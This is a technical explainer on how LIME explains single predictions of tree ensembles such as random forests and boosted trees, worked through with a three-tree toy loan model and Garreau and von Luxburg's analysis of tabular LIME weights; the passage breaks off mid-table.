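# Explaining the predictions of tree ensembles with LIME and anchors

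## What is a tree ensemble, and what does it mean to explain one of its predictions?

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and anchors are two methods for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. Both alter the input many times and record how the model's output changes, without examining its internals. LIME summarizes the results as a few weights, which show which features of the input pushed the output up or down. Anchors summarizes them as an if-then rule under which the prediction almost always stays the same. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016 and anchors in 2018.

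LIME and anchors work on any kind of model, including neural networks. Tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many decision trees into one prediction, are a particularly useful case because anyone with access to the model can list its trees and trace exactly how it reaches a prediction. They can then check an explanation against the model itself.

### Trees, forests and boosted trees

A decision tree sends an input through a series of tests. Each test checks one feature (a recorded property of the input), usually against a threshold, such as whether an applicant's income is at least 30,000. The result determines which test comes next, until the path ends in a leaf, which holds the output. Each test cuts the space of possible inputs at right angles to one axis, so each leaf corresponds to a box. In *Greedy Function Approximation*, Friedman (2001) writes a tree with J leaves as a set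 of non-overlapping regions R₁ to R_J that together cover the whole space, with a constant output b_j for every input x in R_j. The output is therefore constant within a box but can jump at its edges.

Training algorithms choose the cuts greedily. At each step, the standard procedure tries the available cuts and keeps the one that leaves the training examples' target values most alike on each side. Each leaf outputs the average target value of the training examples in its box, or their majority class if the task is classification.

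A random forest grows many such trees and uses randomness to make them differ. Each tree gets its own random sample of the training data, and at every cut the algorithm considers only a few randomly chosen features. To predict a number, the forest averages its trees' predictions. To choose between two classes, it outputs class 1 when more than half of its trees do (Biau and Scornet, 2015, *A Random Forest Guided Tour*). Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, proved that the forest's error rate is at most ρ(1 − s²)/s², where s measures the strength of the individual trees and ρ the correlation between their results. A forest can therefore perform well with only moderately accurate trees if they err on different inputs. On 1,000 German credit records, the individual trees in one of Breiman's forests misclassified about 33 percent of cases, and the whole forest misclassified about 24 percent.

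Boosted trees are built in sequence instead. The first model is a constant, and each later tree is trained to reduce the error left by the sum so far. With squared error as the loss, each new tree is fitted to the current residuals, the differences between the true values and the predictions. In the paper on XGBoost, a widely used boosting program, Chen and Guestrin (2016) write the finished model as F(x) = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_K(x). The input lands in one leaf of each tree, and the prediction is the sum of those leaves' scores. For a yes/no task, a further formula turns the sum into a probability.

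Forests and boosted trees are trained quite differently, but the trained models are much more alike. Boosted trees add up the outputs of their trees, and a forest that averages its trees can also be written as a sum if every leaf value is divided by the number of trees. For an explanation method that only observes inputs and outputs, both are much the same kind of function, one that is constant on boxes and jumps between them.

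Tree ensembles are still widely used on tabular data, such as the contents of a spreadsheet, but other models now rival them. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared boosted trees, neural networks and a pretrained "foundation model" for tables on 3,030 data sets, all at default settings, and found no dominant winner. *TabArena* (2025), a continuously maintained benchmark, still rates boosted trees as strong contenders, while foundation models do best on smaller data sets. Their lead is clearer in finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that gradient boosting accounted for 32 percent of all reported AI uses, against 10 percent for the next most common type of model. Of the firms already using AI, 81 percent used some explanation method.

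### Why readable trees make an unreadable model

A small decision tree needs no separate explanation, because a person can see why it rejected an applicant by following a single path from the top and reading a few tests. In an ensemble, the same applicant follows a path through every tree, and the standard random forest package for the statistical language R grows 500 trees by default. Many of these paths test the same features at slightly different thresholds, and some push the result up while others push it down.

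The trees are often large as well. For regression, the R package keeps splitting until a leaf holds about five training examples, so 10,000 examples require about 2,000 leaves per tree and a million in the forest. Boosted trees are smaller. According to *What Functions Does XGBoost Learn?* (2026), XGBoost limits a tree to six tests in a row by default. That allows 64 leaves per tree, so a hundred trees can still have 6,400. The number of rules a person can take in varies widely. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) cites one case in which users found 41 rules overwhelming and another in which one patient user worked through 29,050.

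Merging the trees into one does not solve the problem. If the thresholds in an ensemble cut each of ten features in nine places, they divide the input space into a grid of 10¹⁰ cells. The model is constant on each cell, and many neighbouring cells share a value, but nobody knows in advance which ones. Another way to merge the trees is to attach a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, then a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on. The final tree reproduces the ensemble exactly, but it can be as deep as all the trees together, which is 600 tests for a hundred trees of depth six. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020) studies how to find the smallest single tree that behaves identically to a given ensemble, and proves the problem NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time.

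A single tree is also not a fair sample of the forest. In a simulated problem with ten classes and 1,000 weak features, Breiman grew a forest whose trees were wrong 60 percent of the time on average, while the forest as a whole was wrong only 2.8 percent of the time. Nearly everything worth explaining in that forest is in how the trees combine, which no single tree shows. Breiman called a forest "impenetrable as far as simple interpretations of its mechanism go". Similarly, Haddouchi and Berrado (2024) write in *A survey and taxonomy of methods interpreting random forest models* that the procedure for building a forest is easy to understand, but the resulting model counts as a black box because its trees are so many and so deep.

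### A forest small enough to print

A toy forest makes it possible to compare explanations with the whole truth about a model. It has three yes/no features, A, B and C, and three trees, written by hand and not trained on data:

- T1 outputs 1 when A holds.
- T2 outputs 1 when A and B both hold.
- T3 outputs 1 when B or C holds, or both.

The forest's score is the average of the three outputs, and its class is "yes" when at least two trees output 1. If the features describe a loan applicant, A could stand for a steady income, B for a repaid earlier loan, and C for collateral, an asset the lender can seize if the applicant defaults. "Yes" means the bank grants the loan. With three yes/no features, there are only eight kinds of applicant.

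| A (income) | B (repaid loan) | C (collateral) | T1 | T2 | T3 | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | no |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | no |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

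The class is "yes" exactly when an applicant has a steady income (A) and either a repaid loan (B) or collateral (C). No tree in the forest contains this rule. T1 alone would wrongly accept applicant 100 (who has only a steady income), T2 would wrongly reject 101, and T3 would wrongly accept 011, 010 and 001. A single new tree that tests A, then B, then C reproduces the class of all eight possible applicants with four leaves, so the born-again approach succeeds here. It would not reproduce the scores, since 101 and 111 share a class but not a score. This difference matters because LIME normally explains a score, while anchors explains a class.

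### What an explanation of one prediction is

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, defines explaining a prediction as showing, in words or pictures, how the parts of an input relate to the model's output. In its example, a model diagnoses a patient with flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, each with a weight, and a doctor can check the list against medical knowledge.

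This is a *local* explanation because it accounts for the model's output on one input and, at most, on similar inputs. A *global* explanation describes the model over its whole input space. A method is *model-agnostic* if it uses only the model's inputs and outputs, not its internal structure. Such a method can be applied to any model, but with trees it ignores a structure that could be inspected directly. Many model-agnostic methods build a *surrogate*, a simple model fitted to the outputs of the complex one, which people read instead. A global surrogate has to match the model everywhere, but a local one only needs to match it around one input.

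To find out how a closed model behaves, a method has to try it on altered inputs, called perturbations. The *perturbation distribution* is the probability distribution they are drawn from, and somebody has to choose it. Suppose a method sets A, B and C in the toy forest by three tosses of a fair coin, so that every row of the table is equally likely. If nearly all real applicants who have repaid a loan also have a steady income, then rows 011 and 010 describe almost no real applicants, yet they make up a quarter of the perturbations the explanation is based on.

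*Faithfulness*, which many papers call fidelity, is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. It is separate from accuracy. If the bank's model wrongly rejects a good customer, a faithful explanation gives the model's actual grounds for the rejection, even if they are bad. One simple measure is the share of inputs on which a surrogate and the model agree. The surrogate "grant the loan to anyone with a steady income" agrees with the toy forest on seven of eight rows, or 87.5 percent. It disagrees with the forest on applicant 100, who is quite likely to ask for an explanation.

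People want local explanations partly because a loan officer, a doctor or an applicant has one decision to judge, and an overview that is right most of the time may be wrong about that case. Developers also use them to catch models that succeed for the wrong reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues recall a medical data set in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the diagnosis. This is data leakage, which means the training data contain a clue that will be missing or meaningless in real use. A model that relies on the clue can still score well on held-out data from the same source, because those data contain it too. If an explanation lists the patient ID among its reasons, developers can see the fault immediately.

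In one worked example, a classifier that was not a tree ensemble sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94 percent accuracy on held-out data. The explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which belong to message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. One explanation was enough to reveal this flaw because it was blatant and affected the post being examined. Someone who read only a handful of explanations could miss a spurious feature that affects only a few unusual inputs.

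What is true around one input can also be false around another. In the toy forest, removing applicant 111's collateral makes no difference, since the score stays at 1 and the class at "yes". Removing applicant 101's collateral lowers the score from 2/3 to 1/3, and the bank refuses the loan. Neither result holds for the model in general. Income is the most influential feature overall, but giving applicant 000 a steady income only raises the score from 0 to 1/3, and the bank still refuses the loan. In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro and colleagues list this among the difficulties of their own approach, since a flexible model can use a feature in different ways depending on the values of the others. In their example, the explanation of a neural network's positive prediction for the sentence "This is not bad" assigns positive weight to the word "bad", which would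 be a poor guide to how the word affects predictions elsewhere.

### From imitating models to explaining predictions

Early methods tried to explain the whole model. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, an algorithm that queries a trained neural network on artificial inputs and grows a decision tree from the outputs. On four data sets these trees, limited to 15 internal tests, agreed with their networks on 86 to 96 percent of test cases. TREPAN treated the network as a black box, and Craven and Shavlik noted that it would work on other opaque models too. In 1996 Breiman and Nong Shang proposed using a single tree to stand in for a tree ensemble. Around 2010 researchers turned to individual predictions. Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko in 2008, and Erik Štrumbelj and Kononenko in 2010, explained a prediction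 by changing or withholding feature values and measuring the effect. In 2016 LIME combined these two approaches by perturbing one input and fitting a small surrogate model to the original model's responses nearby. Anchors, introduced in 2018, replaced the surrogate's weights with a rule whose conditions determine which other inputs the explanation covers.

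## How does LIME explain a single prediction?

LIME's surrogate is usually a small linear formula, and its weights are the explanation. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, divide the work into four steps: choose features a person can understand, generate altered inputs, fit the surrogate, and present its weights. Each step involves choices, and for tables the standard software differs from the original 2016 LIME paper in some of them.

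### The objective

Ribeiro and colleagues write the explanation of an input x as the solution of an optimization problem:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the model to explain, and its output f(x) is a single number. For a classifier, this is usually the probability of one class, and LIME explains each class separately. G is a family of models that people can read, such as linear formulas or small decision trees, and g is a member of G. The function π_x(z) measures how close an altered input z is to x. L measures how badly g matches f in the neighbourhood that π_x defines, and Ω(g) measures how complex g is, for instance by the depth of a tree or the number of nonzero weights in a linear formula. The explanation ξ(x) is the g that minimizes the sum of L and Ω(g).

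The two terms conflict because a longer formula can follow f more closely but is harder to take in. In practice, according to Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME*, the software only minimizes L, and the user limits the complexity beforehand by choosing how many features the formula may contain.

For L, Ribeiro and colleagues use a weighted squared error, summed over the altered inputs:

L = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

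π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is a distance and σ is the kernel width. An altered input at distance σ from the original input x has a weight of about 0.37, and one at distance 2σ about 0.02. Errors that g makes far from x therefore add little to the loss.

### Readable features and the choice of K

The formula for L contains both z and z′ because the model and its surrogate receive different descriptions of the same altered input. A text classifier may turn each word into a list of numbers that a reader can't interpret. LIME's surrogate instead receives z′, a list of ones and zeros that shows which words of the original text are still present. For images, the ones and zeros show which patches of similar pixels are intact and which are greyed out. The original input is a list of ones in this notation. To alter it, LIME randomly picks how many ones to keep and which, turns the result back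 into a text or image z, and runs the model on z.

This translation limits which predictions LIME can explain. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". No list of present and absent patches can explain that prediction, because the sepia tone is a property of the whole picture.

The surrogate is linear, g(z′) = w · z′, and may have at most K nonzero weights. Ω(g) is zero for a formula within this limit and infinite for any other. Finding the best K features exactly would mean comparing every possible set of them, and there are about 10²³ ways to choose ten words from a thousand. The 2016 paper avoids this search by using the lasso, a linear regression with an added penalty on the absolute size of the weights. When the penalty is large enough, all weights are zero. LIME lowers the penalty, which brings features into the formula, until K of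 them have entered. It then discards the lasso's weights, which the penalty has shrunk, and fits new ones for the chosen K features by weighted least squares.

The time LIME takes to explain a prediction depends on the number of altered inputs and the speed of the model, not on the size of the data set. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 altered inputs to explain a prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest in under three seconds on a laptop.

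### The version for tables

A word can be absent from a text, but an applicant cannot be without an age. For numerical columns LIME therefore needs another meaning of "present" and "absent", and the software gets one by cutting each column into ranges. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, set out the procedure in full:

1. The software divides each numerical feature into four bins at the quartiles of the training data, so that each bin holds about a quarter of the examples. It records the mean and standard deviation of the values in each bin.
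2. To make an altered input, it picks one of the four bins at random for each feature, independently of the other features.
3. Within that bin it draws a value from a truncated Gaussian, a bell curve with the bin's recorded mean and standard deviation, cut off at the bin's edges.
4. It marks the feature 1 if the bin is the one that contains the original value, and 0 otherwise.
5. It runs the model on the drawn values and gives the altered input the weight exp(−m / (2ν²)), where m is the number of features marked 0 and ν is the kernel width.
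6. It fits a linear formula that predicts the model's outputs from the marks.

For a categorical feature, such as occupation, the software draws a category according to its frequency in the training data and marks it 1 if it matches the original.

Step 6 uses ridge regression. It chooses an intercept β₀ and weights β₁ to β_d, one for each of the d features, that minimize

Σ π_i · (f(x_i) − β₀ − Σ β_j z_ij)² + λ Σ β_j²

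where x_i is the i-th altered input, π_i its weight and z_ij its mark for feature j. The last term pulls the weights towards zero. With λ = 1 and thousands of altered inputs it hardly matters, and Garreau and von Luxburg found the results indistinguishable from ordinary weighted least squares unless the kernel is very narrow.

Suppose the quartiles of income in a bank's data are 18,000, 27,000 and 41,000, and an applicant earns 30,000, which falls in the bin from 27,000 to 41,000. An altered applicant with an income of 40,000 gets the mark 1, while one with 26,000 gets the mark 0, although 26,000 is much closer to the original. The surrogate receives only this mark, not the exact income that the forest receives. Garreau and von Luxburg conclude that two applicants who share a bin on every feature get the same explanation, apart from random variation, even if the model scores them differently.

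According to the official documentation, LIME defaults to quartile bins, 5,000 altered inputs, ridge regression, at most ten features in the explanation, and a kernel width of 0.75 times the square root of d. (Garreau and von Luxburg put the 0.75 under the root, which makes the width somewhat larger.) The lasso is still available but is no longer the default. If the user asks for six features or fewer, the software adds them one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improves the fit. For longer explanations, it fits all the features and keeps those with the largest weights.

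### How local are the defaults?

At the default width, an altered input that has left the original's bin on m of the d features has a weight of exp(−0.89 · m/d). Even if it has left the bin on every feature, its weight is 0.41, regardless of the number of features. Few altered inputs are close to the original, because each numerical feature keeps its bin only one time in four. With ten such features, an altered input keeps two or three bins on average, and only about 8 percent of altered inputs keep five or more. The chance of keeping all ten is below one in a million, so the original is usually the only one of the 5,000 inputs with that combination of bins.

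Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, note that the default width is above 1 for any table with at least two columns and conclude that it "cannot be regarded as truly local". They tested LIME on a 200-tree random forest trained on wine data with 13 features. The typical gap between the surrogate's probability and the forest's (the root mean squared error) was 0.16 at a width of 1 and 0.38 at the default width of about 2.7. Some increase was expected because they measured each error over a neighbourhood as wide as the kernel, but 0.38 is a very large error for a probability.

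LIME centres its samples on the training data instead of on the input. Molnar considers this a problem, but adds that it makes it more likely that some samples receive a different prediction from the input, which gives LIME something to learn from. This matters particularly for tree ensembles, because their output is constant within each box of the input space. Samples clustered tightly around the input could all land in the same box, which would make every weight zero.

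Step 2 causes another problem because it draws each feature independently. Garreau and von Luxburg observe that even a strong correlation between two features is lost in the altered inputs. Many of these inputs may therefore describe people who hardly exist, like the applicants in the previous section with a repaid loan but no steady income. The forest still scores them, using leaves whose values come from quite different people, and LIME fits its weights to those scores too.

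### LIME on the example forest

The three-tree forest from the previous section has only yes/no features, so LIME doesn't need to bin them. Suppose that in the bank's training data half the applicants have a steady income (A), half have repaid a loan (B) and half have collateral (C). LIME then generates all eight kinds of applicant about equally often. For applicant 111, who has all three, the marks are the same as the feature values.

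It is easiest to begin without a kernel, with all eight rows weighted equally. Because the marks vary independently, the least-squares weight of a feature is simply the average score of the rows that have it minus the average score of the rows that lack it. For income this is 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2. For the repaid loan it is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, and for collateral 7/12 − 5/12 = 1/6. The intercept is 0, so the surrogate is

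g = A/2 + B/3 + C/6

The table compares it with the forest and with the surrogate that LIME fits at its default kernel width, about 1.30 for three features.

| Applicant | Forest's score | Surrogate, equal weights | Kernel weight at default width | Surrogate, default width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 110 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| 101 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
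| 100 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 011 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| 010 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| 001 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| 000 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.00 |

With equal weights, the surrogate matches the forest on four rows and is off by 1/6 on the other four. Its R², the share of the variation in the forest's scores that it reproduces, is 7/8. The errors come from the second and third trees, in which the effect of one feature depends on another. T2 outputs 1 only for applicants with both an income and a repaid loan. A linear formula has no term for "both", so it splits T2's contribution evenly between the two features, adding 1/6 for income to the 1/3 from T1. Applicant 100 has an income but no repaid loan, so the surrogate adds this 1/6 even though T2 outputs 0. The surrogate's score for this applicant is 1/2, compared with the forest's 1/3.

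The kernel changes this balance by multiplying an applicant's weight by w = exp(−1/(2ν²)) for each changed feature. Applicants who keep any given feature therefore have a share q = 1/(1 + w) of the total weight. Income always adds 1/3 to the score through T1 and another 1/3 through T2 for applicants with a repaid loan, who have the share q, so income's weight is (1 + q)/3. Collateral matters only through T3, and only for applicants without a repaid loan, so its weight is (1 − q)/3. The repaid loan adds q/3 through T2 and (1 − q)/3 through T3, for a total of 1/3 whatever the value of q.

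At the default width, w is about 0.74 and q about 0.57. The weights are 0.52 for income, 0.33 for the repaid loan and 0.14 for collateral, with an R² of 0.88. These weights are nearly the same as those without a kernel. As the neighbourhood narrows, q approaches 1, and the weights approach 2/3, 1/3 and 0. These limits are exactly the amounts by which applicant 111's score falls when only one feature changes. The weight for collateral approaches 0 because an applicant with a repaid loan does not need collateral.

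For applicant 100, whom the forest rejects, the kernel width even determines which feature ranks first. The marks now stand for having an income, having no repaid loan and having no collateral, and the last two count against the applicant.

| Kernel width | 111: income | 111: repaid loan | 111: collateral | 100: income | 100: no repaid loan | 100: no collateral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No kernel | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.50 | −0.33 | −0.17 |
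| 1.30 (default) | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.48 | −0.38 | −0.19 |
| 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.37 | −0.59 | −0.29 |
| Towards 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.33 | −0.67 | −0.33 |

At the default width, LIME lists a rejected applicant's steady income first, although it counts in the applicant's favour. Below a width of about 0.85, LIME lists the missing loan history first. This feature also matters most for this applicant, since a repaid loan would raise the score from 1/3 to 1.

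A user cannot simply set the width close to zero. The last row of the table assumes plain least squares, but the software adds a ridge penalty, which dominates the fit once the altered inputs have almost no weight. In the example forest this happens at a width of roughly 0.27, where the 625 or so altered applicants who differ from the original in one particular feature have a combined weight of less than one full example, and the penalty cuts the feature weights by more than half. In Garreau and von Luxburg's experiments, the feature weights shrink to zero as the width approaches zero. Their plots also include a feature whose weight changes sign as the width varies. Molnar calls the choice of neighbourhood the biggest problem with LIME and can only advise trying several widths and checking whether the explanations make sense.

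The training data also affect the weights, even when the forest stays the same. Suppose 90 percent of the bank's past applicants had repaid a loan, instead of half. LIME would then generate far fewer applicants without a repaid loan, and collateral would rarely make a difference. Without a kernel, applicant 111's weights would be 0.63 for income, 0.33 for the repaid loan and 0.03 for collateral. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that such scores are meaningful only relative to the choices behind them, which for LIME include the perturbation distribution. They argue that studies should report those choices along with the scores.

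### Reading the output

The software presents an explanation as a bar chart. Each bar is labelled with a condition that the input satisfies, such as a range of incomes, and its length and colour give the size and sign of that condition's weight. In one of Garreau and von Luxburg's examples, a random forest predicts Boston house prices, and the chart shows that a low share of lower-status residents in the neighbourhood raised the predicted price.

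For a classifier, the weights are in units of probability. A weight of 0.52 for a steady income means that, among the altered applicants as weighted by the kernel, those with a steady income score about 0.52 higher than otherwise similar applicants without one. For a numerical feature, LIME compares the input's own bin with the other three bins combined. A weight for "income between 27,000 and 41,000" therefore does not show whether a higher income would help, because the other bins include both lower and higher incomes. Patel (2026) points out in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* that if the user turns binning off, the weight becomes a slope, which gives the change in output when the feature rises by one standard deviation.

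The software also returns R² and the surrogate's prediction for the input, and both are worth checking before reading the weights. Patel trained a 200-tree random forest to predict from census data whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars, and explained 120 of its predictions. The median R² was about 0.62 with the default bins and 0.545 without them, so a typical explanation left more than a third of the variation in the forest's outputs unexplained. Even when R² is high, the surrogate can fit the input itself poorly, because R² is an average over the whole neighbourhood. For applicant 100 in the example forest, R² is 0.88 at the default width, but the surrogate gives the applicant a score of 0.45 and the forest gives 0.33.

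The weights are a poor guide to changing a decision. Applicant 111 would still be approved if either the repaid loan or the collateral were missing, but not if both were. Someone who subtracts both weights, 0.33 and 0.14, from the score of 1 gets 0.52, just over half, and would expect the bank to approve an applicant whom the forest rejects. For applicant 100, either a repaid loan or collateral would be enough for approval. One cannot tell from the weights of −0.38 and −0.19 that collateral alone would be enough, and they understate what each change would add to the score, which is 0.67 for the loan and 0.33 for the collateral.

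The list of weights also doesn't show a loan officer whether the explanation for one applicant holds for the next. Applicant 111's explanation gives collateral a weight of only 0.14, but applicant 101, who differs from 111 in a single feature, would be refused without collateral.

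## What does LIME report when the model is made of trees?

LIME draws its altered inputs at random, but anyone who knows the model can roughly predict the weights LIME will produce on tabular data. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that the weights of default tabular LIME approach fixed values as the number of altered inputs grows, and derived a formula for those values. For a tree ensemble, the formula depends only on the leaves of the trees and LIME's settings. It shows which properties of the trees appear in LIME's bar chart and which are lost.

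### Weights as differences between averages

The formula is simplest for a very wide kernel, which weights all altered inputs equally. If LIME cuts each feature into p bins (four by default), the weight of feature j is

β_j = p/(p − 1) · (average of f when feature j stays in the input's bin − overall average of f)

The altered inputs land in every bin equally often, so β_j also equals the model's average output over the altered inputs where feature j is in its original bin, minus its average output over those where it is in another bin.

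For example, a model might be a single tree with one test that outputs 1 for incomes of at least 30,000 and 0 otherwise. The income quartiles are 18,000, 27,000 and 41,000, as in the previous section, and the applicant earns 32,000. If past incomes are spread evenly within the applicant's bin, about 87 percent of the values that LIME draws from its truncated Gaussian for that bin are above 30,000. The model's average outputs in the four bins are then 0, 0, 0.870 and 1, and its overall average is 0.468. LIME gives income a weight of 4/3 · (0.870 − 0.468) = 0.54.

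With a narrower kernel, LIME's weight for a feature is still the average output for altered inputs that stay in the original bin minus the average for those that leave, but both averages are now weighted. The kernel multiplies an input's weight in these averages by w = exp(−1/(2ν²)) for each original bin the input has left, where ν is the kernel width. With p bins per feature, the inputs that stay in the original bin on a given feature therefore carry a share q = 1/(1 + (p − 1)w) of the total weight. With two bins, this is the q of the previous section.

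The theorem requires a bounded model, which every tree ensemble is, and an input within the range of the training data. All features must be continuous, and the surrogate must be fitted without a ridge penalty, though the penalty makes little difference unless the kernel is narrow. The theorem also assumes that LIME keeps all features, but dropping one hardly changes the weights of the others because the marks of different features are independent.

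The theorem's guarantee on sample size is very loose. For two features, default settings and a model with outputs between 0 and 1, guaranteeing an error below 0.1 with 95 percent probability takes about 10¹⁶ altered inputs, while LIME uses 5,000. Garreau and von Luxburg's experiments are better evidence for the formula. They ran LIME 100 times on the same input, with 5,000 altered inputs per run. For linear models with 10 and 20 features, the weights clustered around the values given by the formula.

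### Adding up the trees

LIME's weights are differences between averages of the model's output, so the weights for a sum of two models, f + g, are the weights for f plus the weights for g, apart from sampling noise. If a forest averages its trees, LIME's explanation of the forest is therefore the average of its explanations of the individual trees.

The three-tree forest from the earlier sections shows this for applicant 111, who has a steady income, a repaid loan and collateral. Each feature is yes/no, but two equally common values behave like two bins. At the default width, q is 0.57.

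| | Income | Repaid loan | Collateral |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 (income) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| T2 (income and repaid loan) | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| T3 (repaid loan or collateral) | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Average of the three | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.14 |

The last row matches the weights from the previous section, where the surrogate was fitted to the whole forest. The forest's bar chart shows only the repaid loan's total weight of 0.33, which combines its role as a requirement alongside income with its role as an alternative to collateral.

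When boosted trees predict a number, LIME's explanation of the ensemble is the sum of its explanations of the individual trees. This does not hold for boosted classifiers, because LIME normally explains a probability, which is a nonlinear function of the sum of the trees' scores. For example, a leaf that adds 1 to the sum raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73 if the other trees add up to 0, but only from 0.95 to 0.98 if they add up to 3. The difference between averages still gives the right weights, because the probability is constant on boxes, but one first has to merge the partitions of all the trees.

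### What a single box contributes

A tree's output is a sum over its boxes. Each term is a leaf value times an indicator, a function that is 1 inside the box and 0 outside. We therefore only need to know LIME's explanation of one indicator.

LIME's bins divide the input space into a grid, and each cell of the grid is one combination of bins. Suppose that a box A lies inside a single cell and that there are d features. If the input x is in the same bin as A on feature j, the indicator gives that feature the weight

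β_j = q^(d−1) · w^m · I(A)

If x is in a different bin from A on feature j, the weight is

β_j = −q^(d−1) · w^(m−1) · I(A) / (p − 1)

Here m is the bin distance, Garreau and von Luxburg's term for the number of features on which x and A are in different bins. I(A) is the relative importance of the box A, the probability that an altered input lands in A given that it lands in A's cell. It is 1 if the box fills the cell and close to 0 if the box is very thin or lies where LIME rarely draws samples.

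Both formulas depend on which altered inputs fall in the box A. On any feature, the input's own bin carries a share q of the total weight, and each other bin carries a share qw. If x and A share a bin on feature j, an altered input can fall in A only if it stays in that bin and is also in A's bin on each of the other d − 1 features. Multiplying the shares for those d − 1 features gives q^(d−1) · w^m. If x and A are in different bins on feature j, only altered inputs that leave x's bin can fall in A, which makes LIME's weight for feature j negative. A is in one of the p − 1 bins they can move to.

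A real leaf usually stretches over many cells. One can cut it along the grid lines and add up the pieces, but Garreau and von Luxburg's formula for products of functions makes the cutting unnecessary. For a whole leaf it reduces to

β_j = (share of altered inputs that pass the leaf's tests on all other features) · (share that pass its tests on j when j stays in its bin − share that pass them when j leaves)

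where kernel weights count in every share. To get the tree's explanation, one multiplies this by each leaf's value and adds up the results. With access to the trees, one can thus compute the weights that LIME estimates without drawing any altered inputs.

A feature that no tree uses also gets a weight of 0. A leaf with no test on feature j allows every value of j, so the difference in the second factor is zero. Garreau and von Luxburg prove the same result for any bounded model. It holds even if the unused feature is strongly correlated with a used one, because LIME draws each feature independently. A patient ID that the forest never tests can appear in the explanation only through sampling noise. A feature that the forest does use can also get a weight of 0.

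### Distant boxes can dominate an explanation

The bin distance counts the features on which two points are in different bins, regardless of how far apart the points are, so a box can influence explanations on the other side of the input space. Suppose a model with two features outputs 1 in one of the 16 grid cells and 0 everywhere else. At the software's default width for two features, about 1.06, w is 0.64 and q is 0.34. LIME's weights then depend only on which bins the input shares with that cell.

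| Bins the input shares with the cell | Model's output | Weight of feature 1 | Weight of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both (the input is in the cell) | 1 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Feature 1 only | 0 | 0.22 | −0.11 |
| Feature 2 only | 0 | −0.11 | 0.22 |
| Neither | 0 | −0.07 | −0.07 |

(With the slightly larger width that Garreau and von Luxburg take as the default, the first row becomes 0.32 and 0.32 and the second 0.23 and −0.11.)

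The second row is misleading. The input may be three bins away from the cell, in a region where the model is flat, but feature 1 still gets about two thirds of the weight it has inside the cell. Changing feature 1 alone would never change the output for this input. Only a change in feature 2 could, and feature 2 has the smaller bar. The weight of 0.22 is a correct average over the altered inputs, because some of them move into the cell when feature 2 changes and feature 1 stays the same, but it does not describe how the model behaves near the input. Without a kernel the effect is stronger, since feature 1 then gets 0.25 in both of the first two rows.

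Garreau and von Luxburg found the same pattern in a real tree. They trained a two-feature regression tree on a function with a single bump and explained its output at three points. The weights were high near the bump, as expected. The first feature's weight was also high at the other two points, which were far from the bump but in line with it. They also trained depth-3 trees on a sum of the features and on a sum of their squares, and LIME's weights over 100 runs matched the formula.

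They add that such artefacts are less visible with many features, because alignments become rarer. They also suspect that local variation matters more for complicated models. The point about many features is right for a box with limits on every feature, but a leaf limits only the features tested on its path, at most six in XGBoost's default trees. Suppose a table has ten features, and a leaf tests two of them and fills one bin on each. The default kernel is wider for ten features, which lowers q to 0.27. Feature 1 then gets 0.27 for an input inside the leaf's region and 0.24 for an input that shares only that feature's bin. In this case, more features make the two explanations harder to tell apart.

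Averaging many trees does not remove the effect either. If most trees in a forest have learned the same bump, each contributes much the same artefact, which remains in their average.

### Thresholds inside a bin

A forest can place a threshold at any value, but LIME's marks change only at the edges of its bins. The one-test income tree shows how this affects applicants on either side of the tree's threshold and applicants on either side of a bin edge.

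| Applicant's income | Model's output | LIME's weight for income | Surrogate's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26,900 | 0 | −0.62 | 0.00 |
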